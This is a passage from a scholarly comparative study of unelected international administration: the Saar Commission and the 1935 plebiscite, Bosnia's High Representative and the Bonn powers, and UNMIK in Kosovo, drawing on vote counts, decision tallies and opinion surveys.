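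This is some evidence that fair process matters, because the mood improved under the same unelected commissioners. But the end of a long strike would have calmed the territory anyway, and Vallely attributes much of the better atmosphere of the following years to improved relations between France and Germany.

French soldiers were a longer-running grievance. The treaty allowed only a local gendarmerie, but the Commission kept a French garrison. Rault argued that replacing it would take at least 4,000 police, whom he could neither recruit nor afford. The parties thought 1,500 would be plenty. They counted only 155 gendarmes at the end of 1922, when the garrison still had about 4,500 men. When the miners struck again in 1925, the gendarmerie kept order alone without a serious incident. It had at most slightly more than a thousand men, which suggests that the parties' estimate was much better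 than Rault's. The garrison left in 1927, and the last foreign railway guards left in 1930.

### How well it governed

Vallely judges the Commission's competence to be "beyond question". The Commission balanced its budget each year, though with difficulty, and in 1935 handed over assets of about 65.8 million francs. Between 1923 and 1927 unemployment never rose above 3.16%. The Commission set the normal working day at eight hours and took over paying pensions to disabled soldiers and war widows when Germany stopped. Classes in apprentice schools rose from 119 in 1920 to 365 in 1926. Rail passenger traffic grew by 48% in five years, although the railways lost money. The housing shortage eased but never ended.

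Most of these figures come from the Commission's own reports to the League, and Vallely wrote partly to correct what she considered an injustice to the Commission. Van der Goes van Naters agrees that the regime was a material success, but gives most of the credit to the open market the Saar enjoyed. According to Becker's *Deutsch die Saar, immerdar!* (2007), a German Foreign Office official named Voigt claimed in 1932 that Germany was really providing 75% of the territory's revenue. Voigt was hardly neutral, but if he was roughly right, good management contributed less to the surplus than it seems. The best evidence covers the mid-1920s. The French state mines lost money in each year from 1931 to 1933, so people voting in 1935 had recently lived through much harder times than those Vallely describes in most detail.

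The change of currency was useful but caused resentment. The French mines began paying their workers in francs in 1920, and the Commission extended the practice to public employees. More than 70% of railway workers had voted to have their pay increased in marks, but the Commission paid them in francs. In June 1923 the franc became the only legal currency. This spared the Saar the worst of the German inflation, but it also tied the territory more closely to France. Vallely finds that the Commission was less neutral about the currency than it claimed.

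### Popular commissioners, unpopular Commission

The inhabitants liked some of the foreigners who governed them. Waugh spoke neither French nor German, yet when he resigned in 1923, the parties thanked him warmly for defending their rights. His successor, George Stephens, another Canadian, gave speeches in German and drank wine with the locals. He became chairman in 1926, and when he left the following year, shops displayed a model of his grey hat labelled as the crown of the Saar Territory.

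Being local did not help a commissioner if people thought he served France. The second Saar member, Dr Hector, was widely disliked for that reason, and his successor, Julius Land, had little support. In 1924 the League Council replaced Land with Bartholomäus Kossmann, a former union leader and member of the German parliament. The parties objected because he had not been on their list. The local press acknowledged that he was suitable but called his selection undemocratic. But according to a confidential report to Berlin, most inhabitants, whatever their party, thought well of him.

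These reactions separate the possible causes of discontent better than the plebiscite does. People could accept an unelected foreigner if they trusted him to be impartial, and they could object to an appointment while approving of the man appointed. Yet the popularity of individual commissioners didn't carry over to the institution. Hermann Röchling, a steel manufacturer and a leading member of the Advisory Council, wrote fondly of Stephens, but by 1934 he was helping to lead the campaign to return the Saar to Germany.

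### The vote of January 1935

The US State Department's *Chapter III.—Plebiscite (34 to 40)* gives the three choices on the ballot and the official count. The table's percentages are shares of the 525,856 valid votes.

| Choice | Consequence if the League agreed | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union with Germany | German government returns | 477,119 | 90.7% |
| Existing regime | Germany gives up sovereignty to the League, which adapts the regime for the long term | 46,613 | 8.9% |
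| Union with France | Germany cedes the territory to France | 2,124 | 0.4% |

About 98% of the 539,541 registered voters took part. Van der Goes van Naters gives the same vote count for each option but puts Germany's share at 90.36%, because he includes blank and invalid ballots in the total. Germany received at least 83% in every district.

Anyone over twenty who had lived in the Saar on 28 June 1919 could vote, even if they had since moved away. About 50,000 of those registered lived in Germany or were German-born American citizens, so many had not experienced the Commission's later years. Their votes can't account for the result, because even if all 50,000 had voted for Germany, its share without them would still have been almost 90%.

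The organisers took great care to keep the vote secret. Foreigners chaired the polling stations and neutral officials counted the ballots, while 3,300 British, Italian, Dutch and Swedish troops helped keep order. At least some voters distinguished between Germany and its government. The political scientist James Pollock, who chaired one of the stations, notes in *The Saar Plebiscite* (1935) that some ballots marked for Germany also had "gegen Hitler" (against Hitler) written on them.

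### Nation, fear or a verdict on the Commission?

A Saarlander who thought the Commission governed well but wanted to remain part of Germany could not express both views on the ballot. Keeping the Commission meant a lasting separation from Germany, and the ballot did not offer the elected parliament that the parties had wanted since 1921. The vote therefore combined a question about administrators with one about national belonging, and the second mattered much more to most people. The historian Paul Burgard, interviewed in Chemnitzer (2011), *Der 13. Januar 1935*, describes the fatherland as an almost sacred value at the time. Some death notices from 1919 to 1921 even listed the separation from Germany among the causes of death.

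After the Nazis took power in 1933, Saar voters had a strong reason to hesitate about rejoining Germany. Social Democrats, Communists and some Catholics campaigned for the existing regime to keep Hitler out, not because they admired the Commission, so even the 8.9% vote for that regime is a poor measure of the Commission's popularity. Burgard believes that Germany's majority would have been larger without the Nazis. Sarah Wambaugh, an American expert who helped to run the plebiscite, estimated that 95% to 99% would have voted for Germany before Hitler. The Communists and Social Democrats had together won about 30% in 1932, so many of their supporters must have ignored their leaders' advice.

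Wambaugh's estimate may owe something to hindsight, since other evidence makes the result look less inevitable. Voigt warned in April 1932 that Saarlanders might prefer the existing regime to an economically weak Germany, though he had reason to stress the risk because he wanted a deal with France that would avoid a plebiscite. The size of the victory surprised even committed supporters of the German side, according to *Auflösung der Geschäftsstelle „Saar-Verein“ und weitere Entwicklung des Bundes der Saarvereine*, a later chapter of Becker's book.

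Voters were under severe pressure. By May 1934 the Deutsche Front, the Nazi-backed alliance campaigning for Germany, claimed that over 90% of the electorate had signed its membership cards. Its supporters organised boycotts, and many police and officials belonged to it or feared it. Wambaugh saw little physical terror but a great deal of what she called "moral terror". The historian Gerhard Paul, whose work Burgard discusses, argues that people still felt this fear in the polling booth. Burgard thinks intimidation, propaganda and national feeling all played a part. Intimidation probably enlarged the majority but is unlikely to have created it, because every major party in the territory had favoured return to Germany before Hitler took power in 1933.

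Voters had a less clear economic reason to choose Germany. The Saar's coal and Lorraine's iron ore were natural complements, and France was a major customer. Within eighteen months of the vote, consumer prices had risen by 25% to 50% and wages by only 7% to 15%, according to van der Goes van Naters. Voters could not have known those figures in advance, and some may have expected Germany's recovery to help them. Still, the outcome does not support the idea that they simply chose the better provider.

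The Saar voted again in October 1955, this time without Nazi pressure. Busemann (2016), in *Saarabstimmungen*, writes that a majority rejected a European statute that would have kept the Saar separate from West Germany. Only two years earlier, van der Goes van Naters had written that German nationalism was absent there after 1945. The 1955 vote suggests that the wish to belong to Germany did not depend on Nazi intimidation, although West Germany was by then a prosperous democracy, which may also have influenced voters. Busemann also warns that the winning side controlled local memory of these disputes for about twenty years and destroyed records of its opponents, so accounts of a purely natural national choice call for caution.

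The plebiscite shows that competent administration was not enough to outweigh voters' attachment to Germany, but not that they thought the Commission had governed badly. The result supports input-based theories less than it might seem to, because the voters were not choosing elected government over appointed government. Hitler had already abolished free elections in Germany, and most Saarlanders voted to join it anyway. They rejected the source of the Commission's authority as foreign and based on a hated treaty, but the vote can't show whether they would have rejected it for being unelected. The parties' demand for a parliament in the 1920s, which they kept making under commissioners they liked, is better evidence on that question.

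## Bosnia and Herzegovina under the High Representative, 1995–2026

Bosnia and Herzegovina has had an international official above its elected governments since December 1995, and nobody has ever fixed a date for him to leave. The Saar's inhabitants, by contrast, knew from the start that they would vote on their commission's future after fifteen years. Bosnia has also held elections since 1996, so for three decades its citizens have lived under both elected politicians and an unelected outsider and could compare them directly.

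### The office and the Bonn powers

The Dayton peace agreement ended three and a half years of war among Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims), Croats and Serbs. It kept Bosnia as one state but divided it into two largely self-governing "entities": the Federation, mainly Bosniak and Croat, and Republika Srpska, mainly Serb. A small third unit, the Brčko District, later had its own international supervisor. The central government had few powers, and representatives of each of the three peoples could veto its decisions.

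Annex 10 of the agreement created the High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. It gave him the modest tasks of monitoring, coordinating and helping the parties with their own efforts, but it also made him "the final authority in theatre" on how to interpret the annex. According to Beglerović (2022), in *The Role, Expectations and Challenges of High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the first High Representative, the Swedish politician Carl Bildt, had five staff and a budget of 300,000 German marks. After two years the country still had no common passport, currency, flag or number plates, and local strongmen were stopping refugees from going home.

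The High Representative answers to the Peace Implementation Council, a group of 55 governments and agencies, whose Steering Board chooses him. At a meeting in Bonn in December 1997, the council "welcomed" his intention to use his final authority to make binding decisions "as he judges necessary". The Bonn powers, as they became known, let him impose interim laws when the parties failed to agree and act against officials who broke the peace agreement or missed meetings without good cause. Formally, the council had approved his own reading of his mandate. The UN Security Council expressed its support for the Bonn conclusions nine days after the meeting (Stahn, 2001, *International Territorial Administration in the former Yugoslavia*).

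The legal basis has been in dispute ever since. Carlos Westendorp, the Spanish diplomat who held the office at the time, later admitted in an interview that the method was "not very legal". BiH Dayton Project's *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (2022) quotes the interview as part of a one-sided case against the powers. The council's ambassadors maintain that the authority comes directly from Annex 10, which Bosnia's wartime government, both entities, Croatia and Yugoslavia signed. Those signatures give the office some basis in consent, but a thin one, because the signatories were wartime leaders who had agreed only to a coordinator.

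### Counting the decisions

The Office of the High Representative (OHR) files its decisions under eight headings, from state symbols to the media, which are listed in its *Decisions of the High Representative*. The table adds up these records by period. The last row is Beglerović's count.

| Period | Binding decisions | Filed as removals and suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | 120 | 38 |
| 2000–2002 | 293 | 63 |
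| 2003–2005 | 345 | 47 |
| 2006–2009 | 137 | 35 |
| 2010–2022 | 55 | No separate count; 78% of all decisions lifted earlier bans |

In its peak years, the office issued a binding decision roughly every three days. Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader, was High Representative for most of those years, from May 2002 to January 2006.

The right-hand column is a poor guide to how many people lost their jobs. It has only six entries for 2004, yet Ashdown dismissed 59 officials on a single day that June. The office filed 85 decisions that year under the heading for war-crimes suspects, and most of the 59 are probably there. The column also includes decisions that lifted bans, such as a May 2005 notice ending a five-year-old one. It has 22 entries for 2006, although according to Beglerović, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, who took over that January, never dismissed anyone.

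As High Representative, Westendorp removed 16 high-ranking officials. His successor, Wolfgang Petritsch, dismissed 81 officials and imposed 166 laws and amendments in less than three years. The people dismissed ranged from members of the country's three-person Presidency to the head of the housing office in the town of Bratunac, who lost his post in September 2000, according to OHR records.

### A border service by decree

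Before 2000 the central state had no border police of its own. In November 1999 the Presidency sent parliament a draft law to create a State Border Service, but parliament failed to pass it. On 13 January 2000 Petritsch enacted the law himself, and the official gazette published it two weeks later like any other statute. On 7 February eleven of the lower house's 42 members, just over a quarter, asked the Constitutional Court to strike it down. They argued that neither Annex 10 nor the Bonn declaration allowed the High Representative to legislate in parliament's place.

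The court gave its judgment, case U 9/00, that November. According to Stahn, it could easily have refused to hear the case. German courts after 1945 had declined to review the acts of the Allied occupiers because those acts belonged to international law, and the Bosnian court had itself declined to review another body that Dayton created. This time the judges, six Bosnians and three foreigners, took the case on a theory they called "functional duality". On this theory, the High Representative holds an international mandate, but he acts in parliament's place when he enacts a law that parliament could have enacted. The result is an ordinary Bosnian law, which must comply with the constitution and which parliament may amend.

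The Constitutional Court could review the border law, and found it constitutional. But it held that it could not review the High Representative's powers or his decision to use them, so it could not rule on the members' main complaint, that he had no right to make laws. A tenancy court is in a similar position when a guardian signs a lease for a child. It applies ordinary tenancy law to the lease, whoever signed it, but will not reconsider whether the child needed a guardian.

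The judgment had other limits. Only certain office-holders, or a quarter of a parliamentary chamber, could bring such a case, so an ordinary citizen could not challenge a decree directly. Parliament could amend an imposed law, but this power was of little use while each side could veto changes. Stahn also found it unclear whether the court could review dismissals, since a dismissal is not a law.

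In 2006 the Constitutional Court held that the state had violated the rights of two dismissed officials by leaving them without an effective remedy. One was Dragan Kalinić, the speaker of Republika Srpska's assembly, whom Ashdown had removed in 2004. Schwarz-Schilling responded in March 2007 with an order barring any proceedings that challenged a High Representative's decisions. That October the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a case brought by a group of dismissed officials, on the ground that the High Representative was using powers delegated by the Security Council. Dismissed officials could then appeal only to the High Representative's own office.

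### Dismissing the elected

In October 1998 Westendorp banned Dragan Čavić, who had just won a seat in Republika Srpska's assembly. Čavić had said that NATO air strikes on Yugoslavia would also affect Republika Srpska and undermine the Dayton agreement. His party replied that many other politicians had said much the same. Čavić said Westendorp had suspended "the will of the electorate", and he stayed in the assembly. On 30 July 1999 Westendorp gave way and lifted the ban, which he said he had been "compelled to impose". His letter appears in OHR's *Removals and Suspensions from Office*. Čavić became the entity's vice-president in 2000 and its president in 2002.

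Nikola Poplašen's dismissal turned out differently. Poplašen, a former paramilitary who was then president of Republika Srpska, refused for nearly six months to nominate a prime minister whom the assembly would support. He was trying to unseat the incumbent, Milorad Dodik, whom Western governments favoured at the time. When Westendorp removed Poplašen in March 1999, the assembly backed Poplašen, the government resigned in protest, and he talked of defending the Serbs with "sticks, stones, tanks and weapons". Within days the government reconsidered its resignation. Within three weeks the vice-president agreed to take over, and eventually the government told the police to keep Poplašen out of the presidential building.

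Westendorp had the same authority to dismiss Poplašen and Čavić, but only Poplašen's dismissal took effect, because of how local politicians responded. Poplašen was blocking a majority in his own assembly, whereas Čavić had only expressed an opinion that many of his voters shared. NATO troops may also have discouraged resistance, so compliance does not show that people thought Westendorp was entitled to give the order.

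Some local objections were about unequal treatment rather than democracy. In April 1998 Westendorp dismissed the Croat deputy mayor of Drvar the day after two elderly Serbs were murdered there. A Croat crowd later set fire to the international police offices. The deputy mayor's party complained that the High Representative had made no such demands when Croats were killed. A fairer procedure might have answered that complaint. Čavić, however, objected that an appointed foreigner had overruled voters, and no hearing could have put that right.

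### What it achieved, and who approved

The powers produced quick results. Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism* dates the imposed citizenship law to 16 December 1997, six days after the Bonn meeting. A flag followed in February 1998 and the design of the banknotes in March. The new number plates did not show which entity a car came from, so drivers could cross the old front line without revealing where they lived. Petritsch imposed uniform property laws that helped refugees reclaim their homes. Beglerović also credits the office with a central bank, a state investigation agency, value-added tax and military reform.

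Some of these achievements depended little on decrees. Bildt was working on the central bank before the Bonn powers existed, and the entities agreed to transfer their armies to the state, though under heavy international pressure. The office's record is strongest where results are easy to check and many people wanted the same thing, as with number plates and the return of property. Westendorp could choose a design for the national flag, but he could not make people feel loyal to it by decree.

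Opinion of the office divided along ethnic lines, but not as sharply as its politics would suggest.

| Group | Supported its work, February 2005 | Supported its work, September 2005 | View in June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosniaks | 53.8% | 49.5% | 60% thought it necessary |
| Croats | 35.9% | 50.8% | 59% thought it necessary |
| Serbs | 31.6% | 35.6% | 63% did not |

All three groups had the same unelected official, so something other than the lack of an election must explain their different views of the office. Many Bosniaks saw it as protection for a state that Serb leaders wanted to weaken. Serbs had more to lose, because power that moved to the central government came largely from their entity, Republika Srpska. Ashdown said that Serbs wanted to hold on to Republika Srpska, while he wanted them to live "in a state, not in an entity".

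The Croat figures are harder to explain. Support rose by 15 percentage points in seven months, and in that time Ashdown removed the Croat member of the Presidency, Dragan Čović, who faced corruption charges. Many Croats may have been glad to see him go, or the poll may have been noisy. Either way, dismissing a community's elected leader did not reliably turn that community against the office.

Bosnians also compared the outsiders with their own politicians. In 2008 only 40% trusted the European Union's institutions, but 67% were dissatisfied with the Bosnian government, and 79% said no party or politician represented their views. Support for the High Representative may therefore have reflected disappointment with elected leaders more than belief in his right to rule.

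A 2021 poll in Republika Srpska comes closer to separating people's views of a measure's content from their views of its source. That July, the departing High Representative, Valentin Inzko, imposed a ban on denying genocide and glorifying war criminals. Beglerović reports that 60% of respondents agreed that politics should have no place for glorifying war crimes. But 57% agreed with a statement that the High Representative should not have the authority to impose the law and that it had caused more problems than it solved. At least some respondents must have accepted the principle and rejected the outsider's right to enforce it, as input-based theories would predict. The evidence is imperfect because the second statement combined an objection to his authority with a complaint about the law's effects, and because respondents could condemn war crimes in general while denying that their own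 side had committed genocide.

### Did imposition teach politicians to wait?

The best-known attack on the office, "Travails of the European Raj", appeared in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2003. In it, Gerald Knaus, who ran the European Stability Initiative, a think tank, and Felix Martin compared Bosnia's international government to British rule in India. They called it "indirect rule", in which foreigners made the major decisions, approved key appointments and decreed key reforms. The council had justified the High Representative's powers by a post-war emergency, but they had become a routine way to make law. The High Representative also decided the limits of his own powers and did not answer to Bosnian voters.

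Knaus and Martin thought this damaged the democracy it was supposed to prepare. If outsiders set the agenda and pass the laws, local politicians never have to bargain or defend an unpopular compromise to their supporters. Petritsch had seen the same problem as High Representative and called it a "dependency syndrome". He said governing parties could behave as if they were in opposition and defend their nationalist goals to the end, knowing that he would impose the necessary measure and take the blame. Knaus's think tank urged Ashdown to give up the powers, beginning with dismissals.

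Ashdown cited polls, conducted for his own office, that showed broad support for using the powers to speed up reform. His defenders made the better argument that obstruction came first. The Bonn powers followed two years in which nationalist leaders blocked almost everything. The constitution gave them an incentive to do so, because each group could stop a law and then tell its voters that it had protected them. The border law fits this account, since parliament had a draft and seven weeks to pass it. But many decisions went well beyond dealing with obstruction of the peace. The office issued 95 on economic matters alone, and it is hard to see how all of those prevented a return to war.

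The nearest thing to a test came when the office held back. In 2006 the council announced that it would close the office within a year, and Schwarz-Schilling refused to impose reforms even when the United States pressed him to. If dependency had been the main obstacle, politicians should have started to compromise. Instead reforms stalled, nationalist rhetoric grew, and by February 2007 the council had postponed the closure. By Beglerović's count, the office rarely used its powers over the following decade, yet local politicians did not develop a habit of compromise.

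This is evidence against the simple version of the dependency argument, but it doesn't refute it. The office never closed, so politicians could still hope for a rescue, and ten years of imposed law might have left habits that a few years of restraint could not undo. In 2007 Miroslav Lajčák, a Slovak diplomat, showed that a threat could work better than a decree. He announced new voting rules for the state institutions, Serb leaders and Russia protested, and the parties compromised after he issued an interpretation that partly retreated from his decision. Imposition and bargaining could therefore work together. The dependency argument also remains popular with people who have other reasons to want the office gone. At the Security Council in May 2026, Serbia's delegate said that relying on international intervention reduces the incentive to compromise, according to the UN's *Bosnia and Herzegovina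 Must Choose between Strong Institutions, Stagnation, High Representative Says*.

### The conviction of Milorad Dodik

Dodik, whose job Westendorp had protected in 1999, later became the office's fiercest opponent. In 2009, when he was again prime minister of Republika Srpska, he rejected eight laws that Inzko had imposed, and the entity's gazette refused to print them. The entity's assembly planned a referendum on the High Representative's authority in 2011 and again in 2015, but never held it. The 2015 question described his laws as "unconstitutional and unauthorized".

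Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, took office in August 2021 and began using the powers again. In July 2023 he annulled two laws of Republika Srpska, one of which stopped the entity from applying Constitutional Court rulings. He also made it a crime to disobey the High Representative's decisions. Dodik, by then the entity's president, signed the two laws anyway. On 26 February 2025 the state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years, as Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) recounts. The next day the entity's assembly banned the state's courts and police from operating on its territory. The judgment became final that summer and ended his presidency, though he avoided prison by paying a fine.

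Domestic judges removed Dodik from office after a public trial and an appeal. Ashdown, a foreign diplomat, had dismissed officials without either. By the standards of throughput legitimacy, this was a great improvement. But the trial could not settle the deeper dispute over where the rule came from, because Schmidt had created the offence by decree and had also issued the order that Dodik disobeyed.

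The aftermath gives mixed evidence about consent. In October 2025 the assembly repealed several laws it had passed in defiance of the state, and the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik. His chosen successor, Siniša Karan, narrowly won the presidential election that November, and narrowly won again in February 2026 after the election commission had annulled results at 136 polling stations. Voters in Republika Srpska had a clear chance to punish the High Representative's leading opponent or rally behind him, and they split almost evenly in an election marred by fraud.

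### An office without an end date

Schmidt's right to the post was also disputed. The Steering Board had named him without an endorsement from the Security Council, and Russia and China never recognised him. On 11 May 2026 he announced that he would leave, which he called a "personal decision" (OHR, *Christian Schmidt concludes his mandate as High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2026). At the Security Council debate that followed, Russia demanded that the office close immediately, and China said it should not be prolonged. The United States wanted Schmidt's successor to have far fewer responsibilities.

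The Steering Board could not agree on a successor. On 30 June it appointed Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative from the next day and promised a permanent choice by 14 July (OHR, *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council*, 2026). Mavrak's *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku* (2026) reported that Washington wanted the Italian Antonio Zanardi Landi, while European governments preferred René Troccaz of France because they thought he would better represent the EU's interests. The July deadline passed without a decision. On 2 December Crishock said that consultations were continuing and that he would exercise the full mandate until they ended (Federalna, *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a*, 2026). Bosnians had elected a new Presidency and parliament two months earlier, but they had no say in who would hold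 the power to overrule them.

Since 2008, the office's closure has depended on a set of conditions, known as "5+2", rather than a date. Bosnia must settle the ownership of state property and of military property, carry out the Brčko award, make the state's finances sustainable and strengthen the rule of law. It also had to sign an association agreement with the EU, which it did in 2008, and the Steering Board must judge the situation satisfactory. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) records no progress on state property in the six months to April 2026. According to the report, a settlement is unlikely because Republika Srpska rejects Constitutional Court rulings. The politicians who most want the office to close are thus helping to keep it open, though in their view closing it on these terms would mean giving up their claim to the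 land.

A fixed date might have worked no better. The council concluded in 2008 that matters had begun to deteriorate when it first announced plans to leave, and politicians who know when a supervisor will go can wait. But with open-ended conditions, local leaders can prolong supervision indefinitely by failing to meet them, and foreign governments can do so by deciding that they haven't been met. The High Representative also reports on whether the country still needs him. Schmidt's last report described state institutions running on temporary budgets and an upper house paralysed because its members stayed away. That may well be accurate, but after three decades of supervision it could mean either that Bosnia still needs the office or that the office has failed at the task that justified it.

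The length of the mandate is a particular problem for outcome-based theories that, like Buchanan's, accept appointed rule only until elections are possible, because Bosnians have been voting since 1996. After that, the best defence of the powers was that they protected people whom elected majorities threatened, such as refugees whom local officials kept out of their homes. This defence fits the property laws well but hardly applies to the design of the banknotes. It also became harder to make as the emergency receded, and the office never had to persuade the people it governed. No Bosnian vote could have closed the office, so its survival for 31 years is poor evidence of their consent.

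In October 2026 Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, proposed appointing one final High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). The Steering Board would first have to agree on whom to appoint.

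## Kosovo under the United Nations mission, from 1999

The UN took more power in Kosovo than the High Representative ever had in Bosnia. At first its chief official governed Kosovo directly, with no elected government to overrule. Kosovo also has evidence that the Saar and Bosnia lack, because from late 2002 pollsters regularly asked people there how satisfied they were with the UN mission, its head, their own elected politicians and the foreign troops. These ratings can be compared with each other and with the state of jobs and security.

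### One official with all the powers

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. In June 1999, after NATO bombing had forced Yugoslav troops out, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1244. It provided for a NATO-led security force, KFOR, and a civilian mission, the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK). UNMIK had to run the territory, build self-government and support a political process to decide Kosovo's future status.

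The resolution set no final date for UN administration. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), it called for a decision on Kosovo's status only "at an undetermined time" after an autonomous government was in place. Until then, the UN had to respect Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, although nearly all of Kosovo's Albanians wanted independence. The mission's first term was twelve months, after which it would continue unless the Security Council decided otherwise. Closing it therefore requires a new Council decision, which any permanent member can veto.

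UNMIK's first regulation, 1999/1, put lawmaking, government and the courts under the Special Representative, so one person could make a law, carry it out, and appoint or dismiss the judges who applied it. Lemay-Hébert writes in *State-Building From the Outside-In* that the Special Representative also had some independence from the UN. Bernard Kouchner, who held the post until January 2001, relied on his own advisers and sidelined the political department in New York.

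### Local institutions and reserved powers

Kouchner brought Kosovars in as advisers and junior partners. He created an Interim Administrative Council for the main political leaders, enlarged a consultative Transitional Council, and gave each administrative department two heads, one foreign and one local. In *The “Empty-Shell” Approach* (2011), Lemay-Hébert argues that UN officials still treated the territory as if it had no institutions of its own. But Albanians had run schools and clinics in their own language during the 1990s, outside the Serbian state.

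In May 2001 UNMIK issued a Constitutional Framework that divided power with an elected Assembly and the government it chose. According to Knoll's *Legitimacy and UN-Administration of Territory*, the Special Representative kept control of foreign relations, defence, public order, the protection of minorities, publicly owned companies, the railways and the civil registry, and still appointed and removed judges and prosecutors. Knoll, who had worked in Kosovo for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), compares the arrangement to a guardian whose powers shrink as the ward grows up, though in Kosovo the mission itself judged when the local institutions were ready for more power.

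UNMIK's reserved powers affected ordinary politics. It controlled the sale of state companies in a territory desperate for investment, and it decided when people could vote. In 2006 the Special Representative, an unelected official, postponed the municipal elections, which extended the terms of elected politicians. Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2007* (2007) reports that the two governing parties were openly delighted. In 2007 the European Commission still described him as holding ultimate legislative and executive authority. In practice he had less control in the Serb-held north, where UNMIK mostly left officials appointed by Belgrade in charge.

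### Approval from 2002 to 2010

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the American aid agency USAID paid for the surveys. The table shows the percentage of respondents who were "satisfied" or "very satisfied" with each body's performance. The figures up to March 2004 come from UNDP's *Early Warning Report* (2004) and the later ones from Bislimi and Hetemi (2011), in *Public Pulse Report*.

| Survey | UNMIK | Special Representative | Elected government | KFOR |
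|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2002 | 63.8 | 73.1 | 74.1 | – |
| Mar 2003 | 51.9 | 64.1 | 74.9 | 85.4 |
| Jul 2003 | 43.1 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 81.4 |
| Nov 2003 | 28.4 | 43.1 | 68.5 | 77.6 |
| Mar 2004 | 24.7 | 32.4 | 73.4 | 83.0 |
| Mar 2005 | 29.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Sep 2005 | 34.5 | 69.8 | 48.7 | 84.3 |
| Jun 2006 | 30.5 | 70.5 | 43.3 | 81.0 |
| Dec 2006 | 28.0 | 43.6 | 27.2 | 77.5 |
| Jun 2007 | 31.5 | 45.9 | 35.9 | 81.8 |
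| Dec 2007 | 27.7 | 39.6 | – | 83.7 |
| Sep 2008 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 49.9 | 84.2 |
| Nov 2010 | 18.9 | – | 25.1 | 81.7 |

These totals mostly reflect Albanian opinion. The March 2004 survey covered 946 Albanians, 158 Serbs and 136 members of other minorities, and UNDP weighted the results by population. The pollsters redesigned the question in June 2007, so results from before and after that date cannot safely be compared. Lemay-Hébert gives 20.7% for UNMIK in early 2004, but the original report has 24.7%. More importantly, the question was about UNMIK's performance, not its right to govern.

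In November 2002, after UNMIK had governed unelected for more than three years, nearly two-thirds of survey respondents were satisfied with it. Some officials, however, remembered it losing goodwill early. Hansjörg Strohmeyer, a senior UN lawyer, recalled that Albanians greeted the UN with a peace sign and within a week were showing it the middle finger. Lesley Abdela, who worked for the OSCE mission, thought UNMIK had wasted its initial goodwill by December 1999. The surveys do not cover those first years, but if goodwill did collapse in 1999, much of it must have returned. The recorded fall in satisfaction was 39 percentage points in sixteen months.

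### Did the results get worse?

Kosovo's output grew by 47.6% in 2001 and 21.3% in 2002, when foreign money was paying for reconstruction, but by only 3.8% in 2003. Donors committed €975.7 million in 2000 and €120.2 million in 2003. The number of registered job-seekers rose from 257,505 in December 2002 to 287,265 in February 2004. The register is unreliable, because people had to sign on to receive social assistance and officials did not remove those who found work. The number registered had also been growing by about a tenth every year since 2000, so unemployment was already rising while UNMIK was popular.

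Security held steady, with 52.9% of respondents feeling safe outdoors in March 2003 and 56.6% a year later. Judging by statistics on serious crime, the territory also seemed to be calming down. Returns of displaced people, most of them from minorities, improved, with about 3,370 in the first eleven months of 2003, more than a third of the total for the four years from 2000. But 39% of Albanians opposed the return of refugees, so many of the people UNMIK governed did not welcome what it counted as a success.

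Electricity was a notorious grievance. UNMIK had to ask people to put up with winter power cuts, and a senior German official at the power company embezzled €3.9 million. Yet in March 2004 only 2.6% of Albanians named power supply as Kosovo's biggest problem, while 33.8% named unemployment, 30.9% uncertainty over Kosovo's status, and 17.1% poverty. These answers suggest that most people were angrier about other problems, although they don't measure how many hours the power was on, and blackouts may have contributed to a general impression of incompetence.

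In the same survey, 72.7% of Albanians and 83.0% of Serbs held UNMIK responsible for the economy, while only 20.2% and 15.6% blamed the elected government. The elected government's rating hardly changed while UNMIK's collapsed. Both theories can explain the difference. UNMIK held the main economic powers, so people judging by results had good reason to blame it. They may also have forgiven their own politicians for failures they would not forgive in an outsider.

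Later surveys support the first explanation. By December 2006 the elected government's rating had dropped to 27.2%, slightly below UNMIK's. By November 2010 UNMIK had stopped governing, and about 71% of respondents blamed the Government of Kosovo for the economy, while at most 9% blamed international bodies. People had come to blame those who held power, and being elected did not protect politicians for long. However, voters could act against the elected government, as they could not against UNMIK, and in the November 2007 election the largest governing party fell to second place.

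KFOR's ratings make simple hostility to foreigners an unlikely cause. Its soldiers were as foreign and as unelected as UNMIK's officials, yet about four in five respondents approved of them throughout. OSCE's *Measuring the Trust* (2008) reported a separate survey that also found trust in KFOR. But Albanians had reason to be grateful to NATO, and KFOR neither levied taxes nor sold factories. In March 2004, 88.4% of Albanians were satisfied with KFOR, compared with only 11.4% of Serbs.

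### Waiting for an answer about status

People's inability to remove the Special Representative can't by itself explain the fall, since they couldn't remove him in November 2002 either. Kosovo's status had also been undecided from the start. But in 2002 UNMIK had adopted a policy called "standards before status", which required Kosovo's institutions to meet targets on matters such as minority rights and the rule of law before talks on Kosovo's future could begin. The previously vague delay now depended on whether Kosovo met these targets, and UNMIK was one of the bodies judging that.

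Half of Albanians thought the standards mattered because they would open the discussion on Kosovo's status, and a quarter thought they were important in themselves. Asked what most threatened Kosovo's stability, 51.6% of Albanians chose its unresolved status and 26.9% chose social and economic problems. Almost no Albanians or Serbs wanted the international protectorate to become permanent. Support was 0.1% among Albanians and 0.7% among Serbs, who mostly wanted Kosovo to be an autonomous province of Serbia.

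Respondents put jobs first or status first depending on how the pollsters phrased the question, so the two causes are hard to rank. UNDP's published results for March 2004 include no question about whether people resented being unable to vote UNMIK out, so they don't directly test that explanation.

### The riots of March 2004

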